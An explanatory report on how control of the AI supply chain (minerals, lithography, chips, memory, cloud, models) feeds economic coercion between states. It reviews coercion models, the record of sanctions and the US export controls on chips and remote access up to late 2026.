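# Geoeconomics and transformative AI: how economic statecraft could shift deterrence, alliances and the balance of power

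## What is geoeconomics, and where does advanced AI enter it?

Geoeconomics is the use of trade and financial relationships for political or strategic ends, and the study of that use. A government practises it when it cuts a rival's banks off from an international payment system, or when it refuses to let a company sell the rival a machine that nobody else makes. The American strategist Edward Luttwak popularised the word in a 1990 essay, arguing that as the Cold War ended states would pursue their rivalries by commercial means, "the logic of war in the grammar of commerce". *Critical geoeconomics* (Mallin and Sidaway, 2024) traces the word back further, through German writing of the early twentieth century, including a 1925 book on the subject by Arthur Dix. It also points out that Iraq invaded Kuwait in the year Luttwak's essay appeared, so commerce had not displaced armies.

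Economic statecraft, the policy side of geoeconomics, is a government's use of tools such as tariffs, export controls, investment rules, sanctions and subsidies to influence other states. (An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before a good, software or technology goes to a foreign destination, user or use.) *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) treats power as the ability to get a foreign government or firm to do something it would otherwise not want to do, by threatening a loss or offering a reward. Its examples include the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain had troops at the canal and the pound was under attack in the currency markets. The United States, though an ally, threatened to withdraw its support for Britain's reserves, and Britain pulled its troops out.

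Deterrence means preventing an action by making the actor expect it to fail (denial) or to bring retaliation that outweighs the gain (punishment). The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Either can change without the other. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that nuclear theorists conventionally think the outcome of a confrontation between nuclear-armed states depends less on who has more weapons or a stronger economy than on who is more willing to run risks. If this is right, a nuclear state could fall well behind in AI and national income and still deter an attack on itself.

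### The AI supply chain, from minerals to models

AI enters geoeconomics partly because it depends on physical goods that cross borders. Training and running AI models takes compute (processing capacity), which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. Few countries make those chips or their inputs. Several of the inputs are chokepoints, which means that one state or coalition largely controls them and others cannot easily replace them.

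China is strongest in minerals, the base of the chain. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for each layer and put China's at about 99 per cent of primary gallium, a metal used in chips, 90 per cent of rare-earth processing and 93 per cent of graphite processing. Mining is less concentrated than refining. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, but China refines 79 per cent of it. Refiners recover gallium as a by-product of aluminium ore rather than from an ore of its own. China's position therefore rests largely on processing plants, which other states could build given time and money.

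Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, Japan produces roughly 90 per cent of the world's photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings that take the pattern, and of another group of polymers that chipmakers need.

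Chip fabrication centres on Taiwan. According to Counterpoint Research, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) held 75 per cent of the contract chipmaking market in the third quarter of 2026, against 6 per cent for South Korea's Samsung and 5 per cent for China's SMIC. Those figures cover all chips, and TSMC dominates AI chips even more. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that it fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and Akimitsu credits it with about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into a working unit. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) noted, though, that Intel and Samsung both brought chips of the newest "2-nanometre" generation to market before TSMC did. TSMC is also building in Arizona, but the Council on Foreign Relations cites a projection that the US will have only about 28 per cent of leading-edge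 manufacturing by 2032.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. The three suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. This memory gets less attention than lithography, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, considers it the main limit on Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output of computing power could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

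Chip design is an American strength. Nvidia's chips account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, by Stanford HAI's count, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest. In China, however, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. This happened after official Nvidia exports to China paused. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, which may overstate their actual performance.

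Most of the finished chips go to American data centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. China has the advantage in electricity, generating twice as much as the United States. The American shortage is partly due to slow grid connections. Akimitsu notes that a typical new power plant waits about five years to join the grid. Marciniak's *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency figure that data centres of all kinds used only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, so the difficulty is getting power to a particular site on time. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have used cheap land and energy to attract data centres.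 The war with Iran in early 2026 exposed the risk of building there when Iran tried to block the Strait of Hormuz, which raised energy and shipping costs and threatened the route for Qatari helium, a gas that chipmakers use for cooling.

Models are at the top of the chain. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are published, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. The United States leads in frontier development and mostly keeps its models proprietary, while Chinese developers publish many of theirs. Measures of use differ widely. American models drew 93 per cent of visits to the main chatbot websites in August 2025, according to a RAND study cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests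 to many different models, in July 2026. These figures cover different users almost a year apart, and OpenRouter is a single platform, so neither figure is enough to establish which country's models are used most worldwide.

Akimitsu measures market concentration in most of these layers on one scale, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A market with a single supplier scores 10,000, and one with four equal suppliers scores 2,500. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

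| Layer | Market | Index, July 2026 | Leading suppliers' home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerals | Gallium production | 9,804 | China |
| Minerals | Rare-earth processing | 8,100 | China |
| Chipmaking tools | Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | about 10,000 | Netherlands |
| Fabrication | Advanced packaging | 8,100 | Taiwan |
| Memory | High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | South Korea, United States |
| Chip design | Design software | 2,030 | Mainly United States |
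| Data centres | Cloud services | 1,410 | United States |
| Models | Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | China, United States |

Akimitsu concludes that concentration is modest in the markets closest to the user and severe in those closest to the mine. The table counts minerals by country but most of the other markets by firm. For statecraft, those markets should be counted by country too, because a government can give orders to every firm under its jurisdiction. The three largest cloud companies are all American and together hold 63 per cent of their market. Counted as one supplier, they alone bring the concentration index to at least 3,969 (63 squared). By Akimitsu's own count, the index for frontier developers is around 500 by firm and about 5,539 by country. Cloud services and models may therefore give Washington and Beijing more leverage than the competition among companies suggests,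 although a large market share gives little power where buyers can find a substitute.

### Three routes from economic tools to security

One route is to deny a rival the inputs its military needs. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machinery to China partly to reduce the compute available to the Chinese armed forces. This works only if the controls leave China with less compute than it would otherwise have had and the shortage reaches the military. The second condition may not hold, because a government short of chips can supply its armed forces first and let civilian companies go without.

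Economic tools can also change how fast states grow relative to one another, and so how much each can later spend on weapons, research and foreign aid. China aims to double its income per head between 2020 and 2035 while its workforce shrinks, so a lasting shortage of AI could weaken its economy even if its army always had enough chips. The doubtful step in this argument is that leading in AI makes a country grow faster. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a country can gain a great deal by adopting models that others build, and cites a Microsoft survey of generative-AI use in which the United States ranked twenty-fourth, far behind the United Arab Emirates and Singapore.

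The remaining route is through what allies expect of one another. France announced in early 2026 that government bodies would phase out some Microsoft products and other American platforms, which the Council on Foreign Relations connects to reactions against President Trump's "America First" policies. But a government can replace American software without doubting that the United States would fight for an ally, so an argument of this type has to show how one leads to the other.

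The routes can also work against each other. Denying China advanced chips requires Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese companies to give up sales, so a policy meant to weaken a rival may strain the alliances it relies on. The routes also don't cover every way AI might affect security. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, also considers how well governments understand and adapt to a changing strategic situation, which trade policy affects only indirectly.

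### Why economists treat this as a research problem

After the Second World War, economists left most of the study of geoeconomics to political scientists and historians. In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) suspect that the post-war order made the subject seem obsolete. They attribute its return to renewed rivalry between great powers, and argue that economists now have better tools to study it, including network analysis and modern trade models.

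Transformative AI gives economists a further reason to study geoeconomics. The term means AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most of the work people do. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) lists geoeconomics as one of nine "Grand Challenges", alongside topics such as growth, income distribution and AI safety. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the three economists count AI as transformative if it raises the growth of total-factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, to at least three to five times its historical average. If two countries start level and productivity grows by 1 per cent a year in one and by 3 to 5 per cent in the other, after ten years the faster country gets between 22 and 47 per cent more output from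 the same workers and machines. A gap that large, opening that quickly, would matter to any defence ministry, and whether it opens depends on growth, scarce inputs and market structure, which economists already study.

The agenda lists four questions under this heading: how transformative AI will reshape the economics of deterrence and the balance of power; how it will affect the stability of economic and military alliances and rivalries; how it will change the economics of cyber warfare and the defence of critical infrastructure; and whether regulation can manage a technology with both civilian and military uses without holding back growth. It provides no model for answering them. Its definition of geoeconomics follows nearly word for word that of Clayton and colleagues, who explicitly leave military issues aside, yet its first question is about deterrence.

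Economists have so far done little to close that gap. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, presents sixteen papers from a September 2025 Stanford conference, and none is mainly about sanctions, deterrence or alliances. The closest is by Athey and Morton, who show how countries that import AI from monopolistic suppliers could lose jobs and purchasing power at the same time.

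### Today's AI and the AI that some arguments assume

The conference organisers told their contributors to "suspend disbelief" and assume AI far beyond what existed. This is a reasonable way to explore a possibility, but the results depend on that assumption. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes a far more modest estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who in 2024 put AI's contribution to US total-factor productivity at a total of no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. He based it on the share of existing tasks that AI can take over and the saving on each. Models have improved enormously since, and the estimate may be too low. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) explains that this method would fail if AI also does research, so that its discoveries speed up further discoveries, or if it surpasses people at cognitive work of every difficulty and can automate all of it.

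Some security arguments assume even more capable AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for sole dominance through AI. Its argument depends on superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites that proposal as an example of the hype about military AI. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) considers whether the greatest dangers lie in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across cognitive tasks, when governments would have to guess how close a rival was to achieving it.

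According to a public statement that the agenda's three authors helped to organise, AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (Forbes, 2026). Because this is uncertain, later sections mark whether each argument needs only today's AI or more powerful systems. For example, a Chinese embargo on gallium would hurt chipmakers however AI develops. But attacking a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining permanent dominance makes sense only to a government that expects the AI inside them to provide that dominance.

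## How does control of a traded good become power over another state?

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic answer in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), a study of how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade with weaker neighbours. He argued that both sides gained from the trade, but unequally, and that the side that could more easily do without it had power over the other because it could threaten to stop trading. In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for under 2 per cent of Germany's, so a break would have severely damaged Bulgaria's economy but done little harm to Germany's.

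Hirschman distinguished two ways in which trade adds to a state's power. The supply effect is the strength a state gains directly from imports, such as metals and fuel for its army. The influence effect comes from being able to interrupt the trade. Its size depends on how much the other country gains from the trade, how long and painful the search for replacements would be, and how many people there depend on the trade for their living and would press their government to give way. Selling AI chips to China has both effects, because it adds to the compute China can use and gives the United States something to withhold later. Much of the dispute over chip exports is about which effect is larger.

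Hirschman mostly compared pairs of countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman studied networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. A state with legal authority or influence over a hub can cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. SWIFT, for example, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure. Such a state can also monitor the hub's traffic, which they call the panopticon effect. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing.

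A state can watch a target only while the target keeps using the hub, so a state that cuts the target off loses that information. In the AI supply chain, the ability to watch and the ability to cut off also come from different products. Once a company has sold a chip, it can see little of what the buyer does with it. A cloud company that rents out chips knows who its customers are and how much compute each one uses, and it can close an account at any time.

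### The bargain behind a threat

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model these ideas in three stages. First, every government sets policies for its own firms, such as subsidies and import limits. A dominant state, the "hegemon", then makes demands of foreign firms and threatens to cut off any that refuse from every input it controls. Finally, the firms decide whether to comply, and production follows.

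The demand may be for money, for a change in what the firm buys, or for a political concession. The dominant state has no legal authority over the firm, so the firm complies only if that leaves it at least as well off as refusing:

V − T ≥ V₀

Here V is the firm's profit with full access, T is the cost of meeting the demand, and V₀ is its profit after being cut off and buying the best replacements it can find. The dominant state's power over the firm is V − V₀, the highest cost the firm would accept to keep its access. A firm that earns 100 with a foreign payment service and 70 without it will accept any demand that costs it up to 30.

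*Geoeconomic Pressure* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the chip industry. The United States wanted the Dutch company ASML to stop selling lithography machines to China. It threatened to apply the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. ASML also buys from American suppliers. The company reported lower sales to China as a result of the controls.

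Dominant states often threaten companies because a company is easier to coerce than a government. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, explain that a firm considers only its own cost of complying and ignores how compliance by many firms together changes the world economy in the dominant state's favour. A government is more likely to consider this wider effect, but if it complies, it can also make domestic firms comply that the dominant state cannot pressure directly.

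A dominant state gains further power by tying threats together, so that a target that breaches one relationship loses all of them. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) call these joint threats in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*. A company that needs both dollar payments and American chips has more to lose from a single act of defiance than one that needs only one of them. Joint threats can also help the target. A country that borrows under China's Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of loans and infrastructure projects, risks its trade with China if it defaults. This makes default less tempting, so China can safely lend more and ask for political concessions in return.

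Some demands increase a dominant state's power even over countries it never approached. The United States pressed European companies to stop buying telecommunications equipment from Huawei. Such equipment becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, so each European company that stopped buying made Huawei's equipment less attractive elsewhere, including in countries where Washington had little leverage.

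Other governments can anticipate these threats. The firm in the example earns 100 but gives up 30, so its country ends up with 70, no better off than if the foreign service had cut it off. If a well-developed home service would let the firm earn 80, the government would do better to ban the foreign service and build up the home one. It can't simply keep both. Payment services work better the more people use them, so every customer of the foreign service weakens the home service that the country would fall back on.

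Clayton and colleagues call such measures anti-coercion policy. In the simplest version of their model, every country cuts itself off completely and the dominant state loses all its power. Each country then has its own small, inferior system, and all of them are worse off than if no state had been able to make threats. Clayton and colleagues describe full separation as an extreme result, and their general model produces only a tendency towards it. That tendency can reinforce itself, because each departure makes the shared system less useful to the countries that remain.

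A dominant state can respond by making its goods harder to give up, for instance by selling them cheaply so that foreign rivals never grow large enough to replace them. It can also gain by limiting its demands. If it promises to take only 10 from the firm in the example, the firm keeps 90, which is more than the 80 it could earn with the home service alone. The firm then has reason to stay, and the dominant state collects 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues interpret the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization in this way, arguing that rules that restrained the United States also kept other countries inside an economy centred on it.

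The weak point is the dominant state's promise to limit what it takes from other countries. Once those countries have let their own alternatives decline, the dominant state could break its promise and take more. The model assumes that the promise holds, and it leaves open when a dominant state would prefer to keep it.

### Why power rises steeply near full control

A simplified version of the model puts a number on what the target would lose. Suppose an input takes up a share b of the target's costs and the coercing state controls a share w of its supply. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers when relative prices change. A high s means that one supplier's product does nearly as well as another's. If the state withdraws its share, the target's costs rise by

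(b / (s − 1)) × −ln(1 − w)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Losing suppliers with a share w hurts the buyer as much as if the price of the input had risen by a factor of (1/(1 − w)) to the power 1/(s − 1). With s = 3 and w = 0.90 the factor is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. If the input makes up 5 per cent of costs, total costs rise by 0.05 × ln 3.2, which is 5.8 per cent in log terms. (For small changes, log terms and ordinary percentages are nearly the same.)

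The table shows the loss for an input that makes up 5 per cent of costs. The outer columns use the elasticities that Clayton and colleagues chose for financial services (1.78) and for all other goods and services (6).

| Share controlled | s = 1.78 | s = 3 | s = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.4% | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| 85% | 12.2% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 14.8% | 5.8% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 19.2% | 7.5% | 3.0% |
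| 99% | 29.5% | 11.5% | 4.6% |

Increasing control of the market from 50 to 90 per cent more than triples the target's loss, and going from 90 to 99 per cent doubles it again. The loss depends on how much supply is left, which falls from a tenth of the market at 90 per cent control to a hundredth at 99 per cent.

The same arithmetic explains why coalitions matter. If two states each control 45 per cent of an input, either one acting alone could impose a loss of 1.5 per cent (with s = 3). If they withdraw together, the loss is 5.8 per cent, almost twice the sum of the two separate losses, because the target can no longer replace one state's supply with the other's.

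Clayton and colleagues measure the target's lost profits rather than its higher costs. If the target has no producers of its own, their formula is the one above multiplied by β/(1 − β), where β describes how output rises as a firm uses more of every input. They set β to 0.8, which gives a multiplier of 4, so the 5.8 per cent rise in costs becomes a 23 per cent fall in profits, again in log terms. Their full version also lets the target buy from domestic suppliers.

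They applied the full version to trade data for 2019. American power rested heavily on finance, while Chinese power came almost entirely from goods. On average, the United States supplied 22 per cent of a country's imported financial services, and it and its allies together supplied 78 per cent. Among the fourteen countries in the main comparison, the United States had the least power over China, which produces much of what it needs. These estimates combine chips with all other goods, so they are of little use for judging any particular chokepoint.

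The formula's assumptions limit how well it applies to AI. It describes the medium run, after the target has had time to rearrange its purchases, so the first months of a cut-off could be much worse. It also holds prices constant, which assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand easily. If a state with 90 per cent of the market withdrew, those suppliers would have to sell the target roughly ten times as much as before.

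The formula also uses an input's share of costs to measure its importance. Akimitsu argues that this is misleading for the inputs furthest up the AI supply chain. A rise in the price of a mineral barely changes the cost of the finished product, and the danger is losing the mineral altogether. Suppose gallium made up one ten-thousandth of a manufacturer's costs. With s = 3, even a state with 99 per cent of the supply could raise those costs by only 0.02 per cent. But a factory that cannot work without gallium would stop if its supply were cut off. The formula can represent this only if s is very close to 1, and the predicted loss grows without limit as s approaches 1.

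### What a second supplier of AI chips would change

If a medium-sized country buys 99 per cent of its AI chips from American companies and Huawei then wins a tenth of that market, the loss that Washington could threaten falls by half, according to the formula. The country becomes harder for Washington to coerce without becoming dependent on China. With AI chips at 5 per cent of costs and s = 3, the United States could still impose a loss of 5.8 per cent, while China could impose only 0.3 per cent by withdrawing Huawei's chips.

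A ten-point fall in the American share reduces the threatened loss by more when the share starts higher. The loss shrinks by 30 per cent if the share falls from 90 to 80 per cent, and by 37 per cent if it falls from 95 to 85 per cent. Writing for a general audience, Clayton and colleagues say that a medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion if an alternative has even a tenth of the market. The simple formula supports the more cautious claim that a small rival takes away much of a near-monopolist's power, but a supplier with 85 or 90 per cent of the market still has plenty.

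Huawei also can't easily expand beyond its tenth of the market, because a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips it can make. A country that lost its American chips would have to compete with Chinese buyers for Huawei's, and prices would rise. One small country might still get what it needed, but several large ones cut off together could not. Customers would also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, so Huawei's would be a poorer substitute at first.

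Huawei is a domestic company and already China's leading supplier, so cutting off the remaining American chips would hurt China less than the American share of the world market suggests. But the formula uses buyers' choices to estimate how good a substitute is, and Chinese buyers could not choose freely while official Nvidia exports were paused. Huawei's share may therefore overstate how well its chips can replace American ones.

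The model is also harder to apply to China for a more basic reason. It describes a bargain in which the dominant state hopes never to carry out its threat. A control meant to keep compute from a rival's army works only if the state does carry it out, and there is no concession to bargain over. In *The Great Game*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) come closer to this case by modelling two dominant states that trade with each other. Each state weighs the profit from a sale against the effect on both states' power over the rest of the world. Under the model's "containment" policy, a state limits its sales to the rival and presses other countries to stop buying from the rival.

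### The record of sanctions

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and co-authors, is the best-known attempt to count how often economic pressure works. The third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War. It gives each episode two ratings from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning state got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. An episode counts as a success if the two ratings multiply to 9 or more. By this measure, 34 per cent of the episodes succeeded. Demands for modest policy changes succeeded most often, at 51 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for attempts to weaken the target's military and 21 per cent for attempts to stop a military adventure.

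The political scientist Robert Pape thought such figures far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition had found among 115 cases, and accepted only five. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, and that in eight the target had never made the concession. Most of the rest were trade disputes, which he did not count as sanctions. His count put the success rate below 5 per cent.

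Much of the disagreement is about when to count sanctions as a success. Pape did so only when he found no more credible explanation for the target's change of course. Hufbauer and his colleagues also counted cases where sanctions had contributed alongside other tools, including military ones. Pape's test suits a government hoping that sanctions will be enough by themselves, but it is too strict for one deciding whether to add them to a wider effort. The political scientist David Baldwin argued that economic tools should be compared with the available alternatives. His reason, as *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, is that hardly any tool achieves full compliance.

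Both counts probably miss many of the successes. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so before the sanctions start, and such cases attract little notice. Governments therefore impose sanctions mostly on targets that have already decided to hold out. Threats of sanctions could often succeed even if the success rate of imposed sanctions is low.

Daniel Drezner's *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) adds that the outcome depends on what the two states expect of each other. An adversary expects its opponent to use any concession against it in a later dispute, so it resists even when the sanctions do serious economic damage. An ally has less to fear from conceding. Yet governments are more willing to sanction adversaries, whose losses they welcome, so they use sanctions most often against the states that concede least.

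The two Koreas illustrate the difference between pressuring an ally and pressuring an adversary. South Korea gave up its purchase of a French plutonium-reprocessing plant in 1976 under American pressure, while North Korea built nuclear weapons despite far heavier sanctions. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of economic pressure, because Washington could also threaten to withdraw its military protection from South Korea. Britain's retreat from Suez also fits the pattern of allies yielding. Applied to AI chips, Drezner's reasoning suggests that the United States will find it easier to stop a Dutch company selling to China than to change Beijing's policies by withholding chips.

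Resistance may also grow once a government recognises that it is being coerced. Gurney and colleagues model a target whose government at first passes foreign pressure on, then mobilises against it after tracing its source. They explored the idea with simulations, so it remains a hypothesis. But it suggests that a model in which firms only compare profits is incomplete, because a government can forbid its companies to comply or pay them to hold out.

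### Russia's preparations and the sanctions of 2022

Russia had years to prepare for financial sanctions. After it seized Crimea in 2014 and faced the first sanctions, it developed its own interbank messaging system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the share of Russia's imported financial services coming from the United States and its allies fell from about 93 to 84 per cent, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. In the simple formula, the change in share accounts for a fall of about 31 per cent. Russia had also cut the share of its financial spending that went abroad, which reduced the coalition's power further.

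The sweeping sanctions that followed the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did less immediate damage than forecasters expected. In April 2022 the International Monetary Fund predicted that Russia's economy would shrink by 8.5 per cent that year, but it shrank by less than 3 per cent. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this was partly because Russia had prepared.

The evidence for that explanation is thin, and the authors themselves call it "not conclusive". The measured fall in Russia's dependence differs between versions of the trade data, and one version shows only a slight decline. Russia also kept selling oil and gas, which brought in foreign currency that no payment system could have replaced. The episode is consistent with the idea that a modest alternative takes away much of a coalition's power, but that effect can't be separated from the others.

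### How companies say they respond

Case counts record what governments did but miss much of what happened inside companies. Clayton and colleagues therefore used language models to read about 1.2 million documents, mostly financial analysts' reports and transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. For each type of pressure (tariffs, sanctions and export controls), the models answered a fixed set of questions, such as which country had imposed the measure and whether the company was raising its prices. Because executives also discuss measures they fear, the method can pick up threats that no government has carried out.

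The models recorded a response only if the company itself attributed it to the policy. For example, the expansion of an American factory counted if the firm said it was because of tariffs, but not if the firm mentioned both without linking them. Agreement was high among the three language models compared, and between their answers and those of human readers. Of 100 Chinese firms on American export-control lists, a quarter had mentioned being affected by export controls at least once, compared with 6.7 per cent of other Chinese firms.

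The semiconductor supply chain accounted for 45 per cent of the export-control pressure that companies reported. The United States was the source of 63 per cent of that pressure, and China was the target of 64 per cent. American controls and sanctions on China also tended to concentrate on products where the formula predicts a large loss. Washington seems to choose its targets roughly in line with the model, although that does not show that the pressure achieves its aims.

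*Geoeconomic Pressure* finds that firms facing tariffs mostly changed their prices, while firms facing export controls were unusually likely to invest in research and development. This investment response came almost entirely from China. Among Chinese firms, those facing export controls were about 33 percentage points more likely to report raising research spending than those that were not, after allowing for industry and date. For firms from other countries, the difference was about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Western companies largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China.

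These answers support both halves of the model. Firms in friendly countries complied under pressure, while Chinese firms searched for alternatives, as the theory of anti-coercion predicts. The evidence has limits, however. Executives choose what to tell investors, and a Chinese executive has good reason to announce patriotic research whether or not the controls prompted it. Analysts' reports show similar results, which eases that worry but doesn't remove it, since analysts get much of their information from the companies. Firms under the heaviest sanctions also tend to stop holding earnings calls, so the worst-hit targets are missing. Nor does research spending show that a firm has replaced the lost input. Chinese chipmakers could spend far more and still fail to match the machines and memory they can no longer buy.

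## How far do US controls on chips, computing and investment hold back China's AI?

US controls have limited China's compute much more clearly than they have held back its AI models. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects that in 2027 the United States will have seven times as much compute as Chinese companies can use if its controls are lenient, and twelve times as much if it enforces strict ones. Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. The controls explain only part of the compute gap, because American companies also spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies.

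### From a ban to licensed sales

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. At first the rule covered only chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia kept selling to China by designing the A800 and H800, which had slower links but the same AI processing speed as its best products. BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H100's processing speed but plenty of fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its own chips.

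In its last days the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exemptions that depended on the buyer's country. It also added a control on the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

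US policy towards China then changed several times. The administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and agreed in August to take 15 per cent of the revenue. But Beijing objected and pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing speed, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue.

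In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The conditions in the Federal Register limited shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of its sales to customers in the United States, and required the buyer to screen out unauthorised remote users. These shipments had halted by late November 2026, according to *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times.

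### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Throughout these years, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them in data centres abroad and use them over the internet, an arrangement known as remote access. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that supplying computing power through the cloud was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Large data centres in Malaysia became a key source of compute for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that Parekh summarises in *AI* (2026).

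The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule does not make renting compute itself an export. A company's nationality depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company counts as Chinese. If a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator also needs a licence.

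A volume is significant if it exceeds 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

About 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at 36,000 each, also reach the threshold.

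DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s. The same work would take five months on 760 chips. A Chinese customer could therefore stay just below the threshold and still repeat the training of a strong 2024 model, but would have far too little compute to train a 2026 frontier model.

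Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together towards the threshold if their operators have linked them to share work, so unlinked sites that each stay below it may still be able to serve Chinese customers. Such sites would be of little use for training a large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly. They would work better for running a finished model, since each request needs only a few chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to adapt by training models at home and running them overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

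Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", so the main penalty is losing access to new chips. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. This exemption could be hard to enforce. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, runs recommender systems and also develops AI models, so a data centre would have to know what ByteDance was using its chips for.

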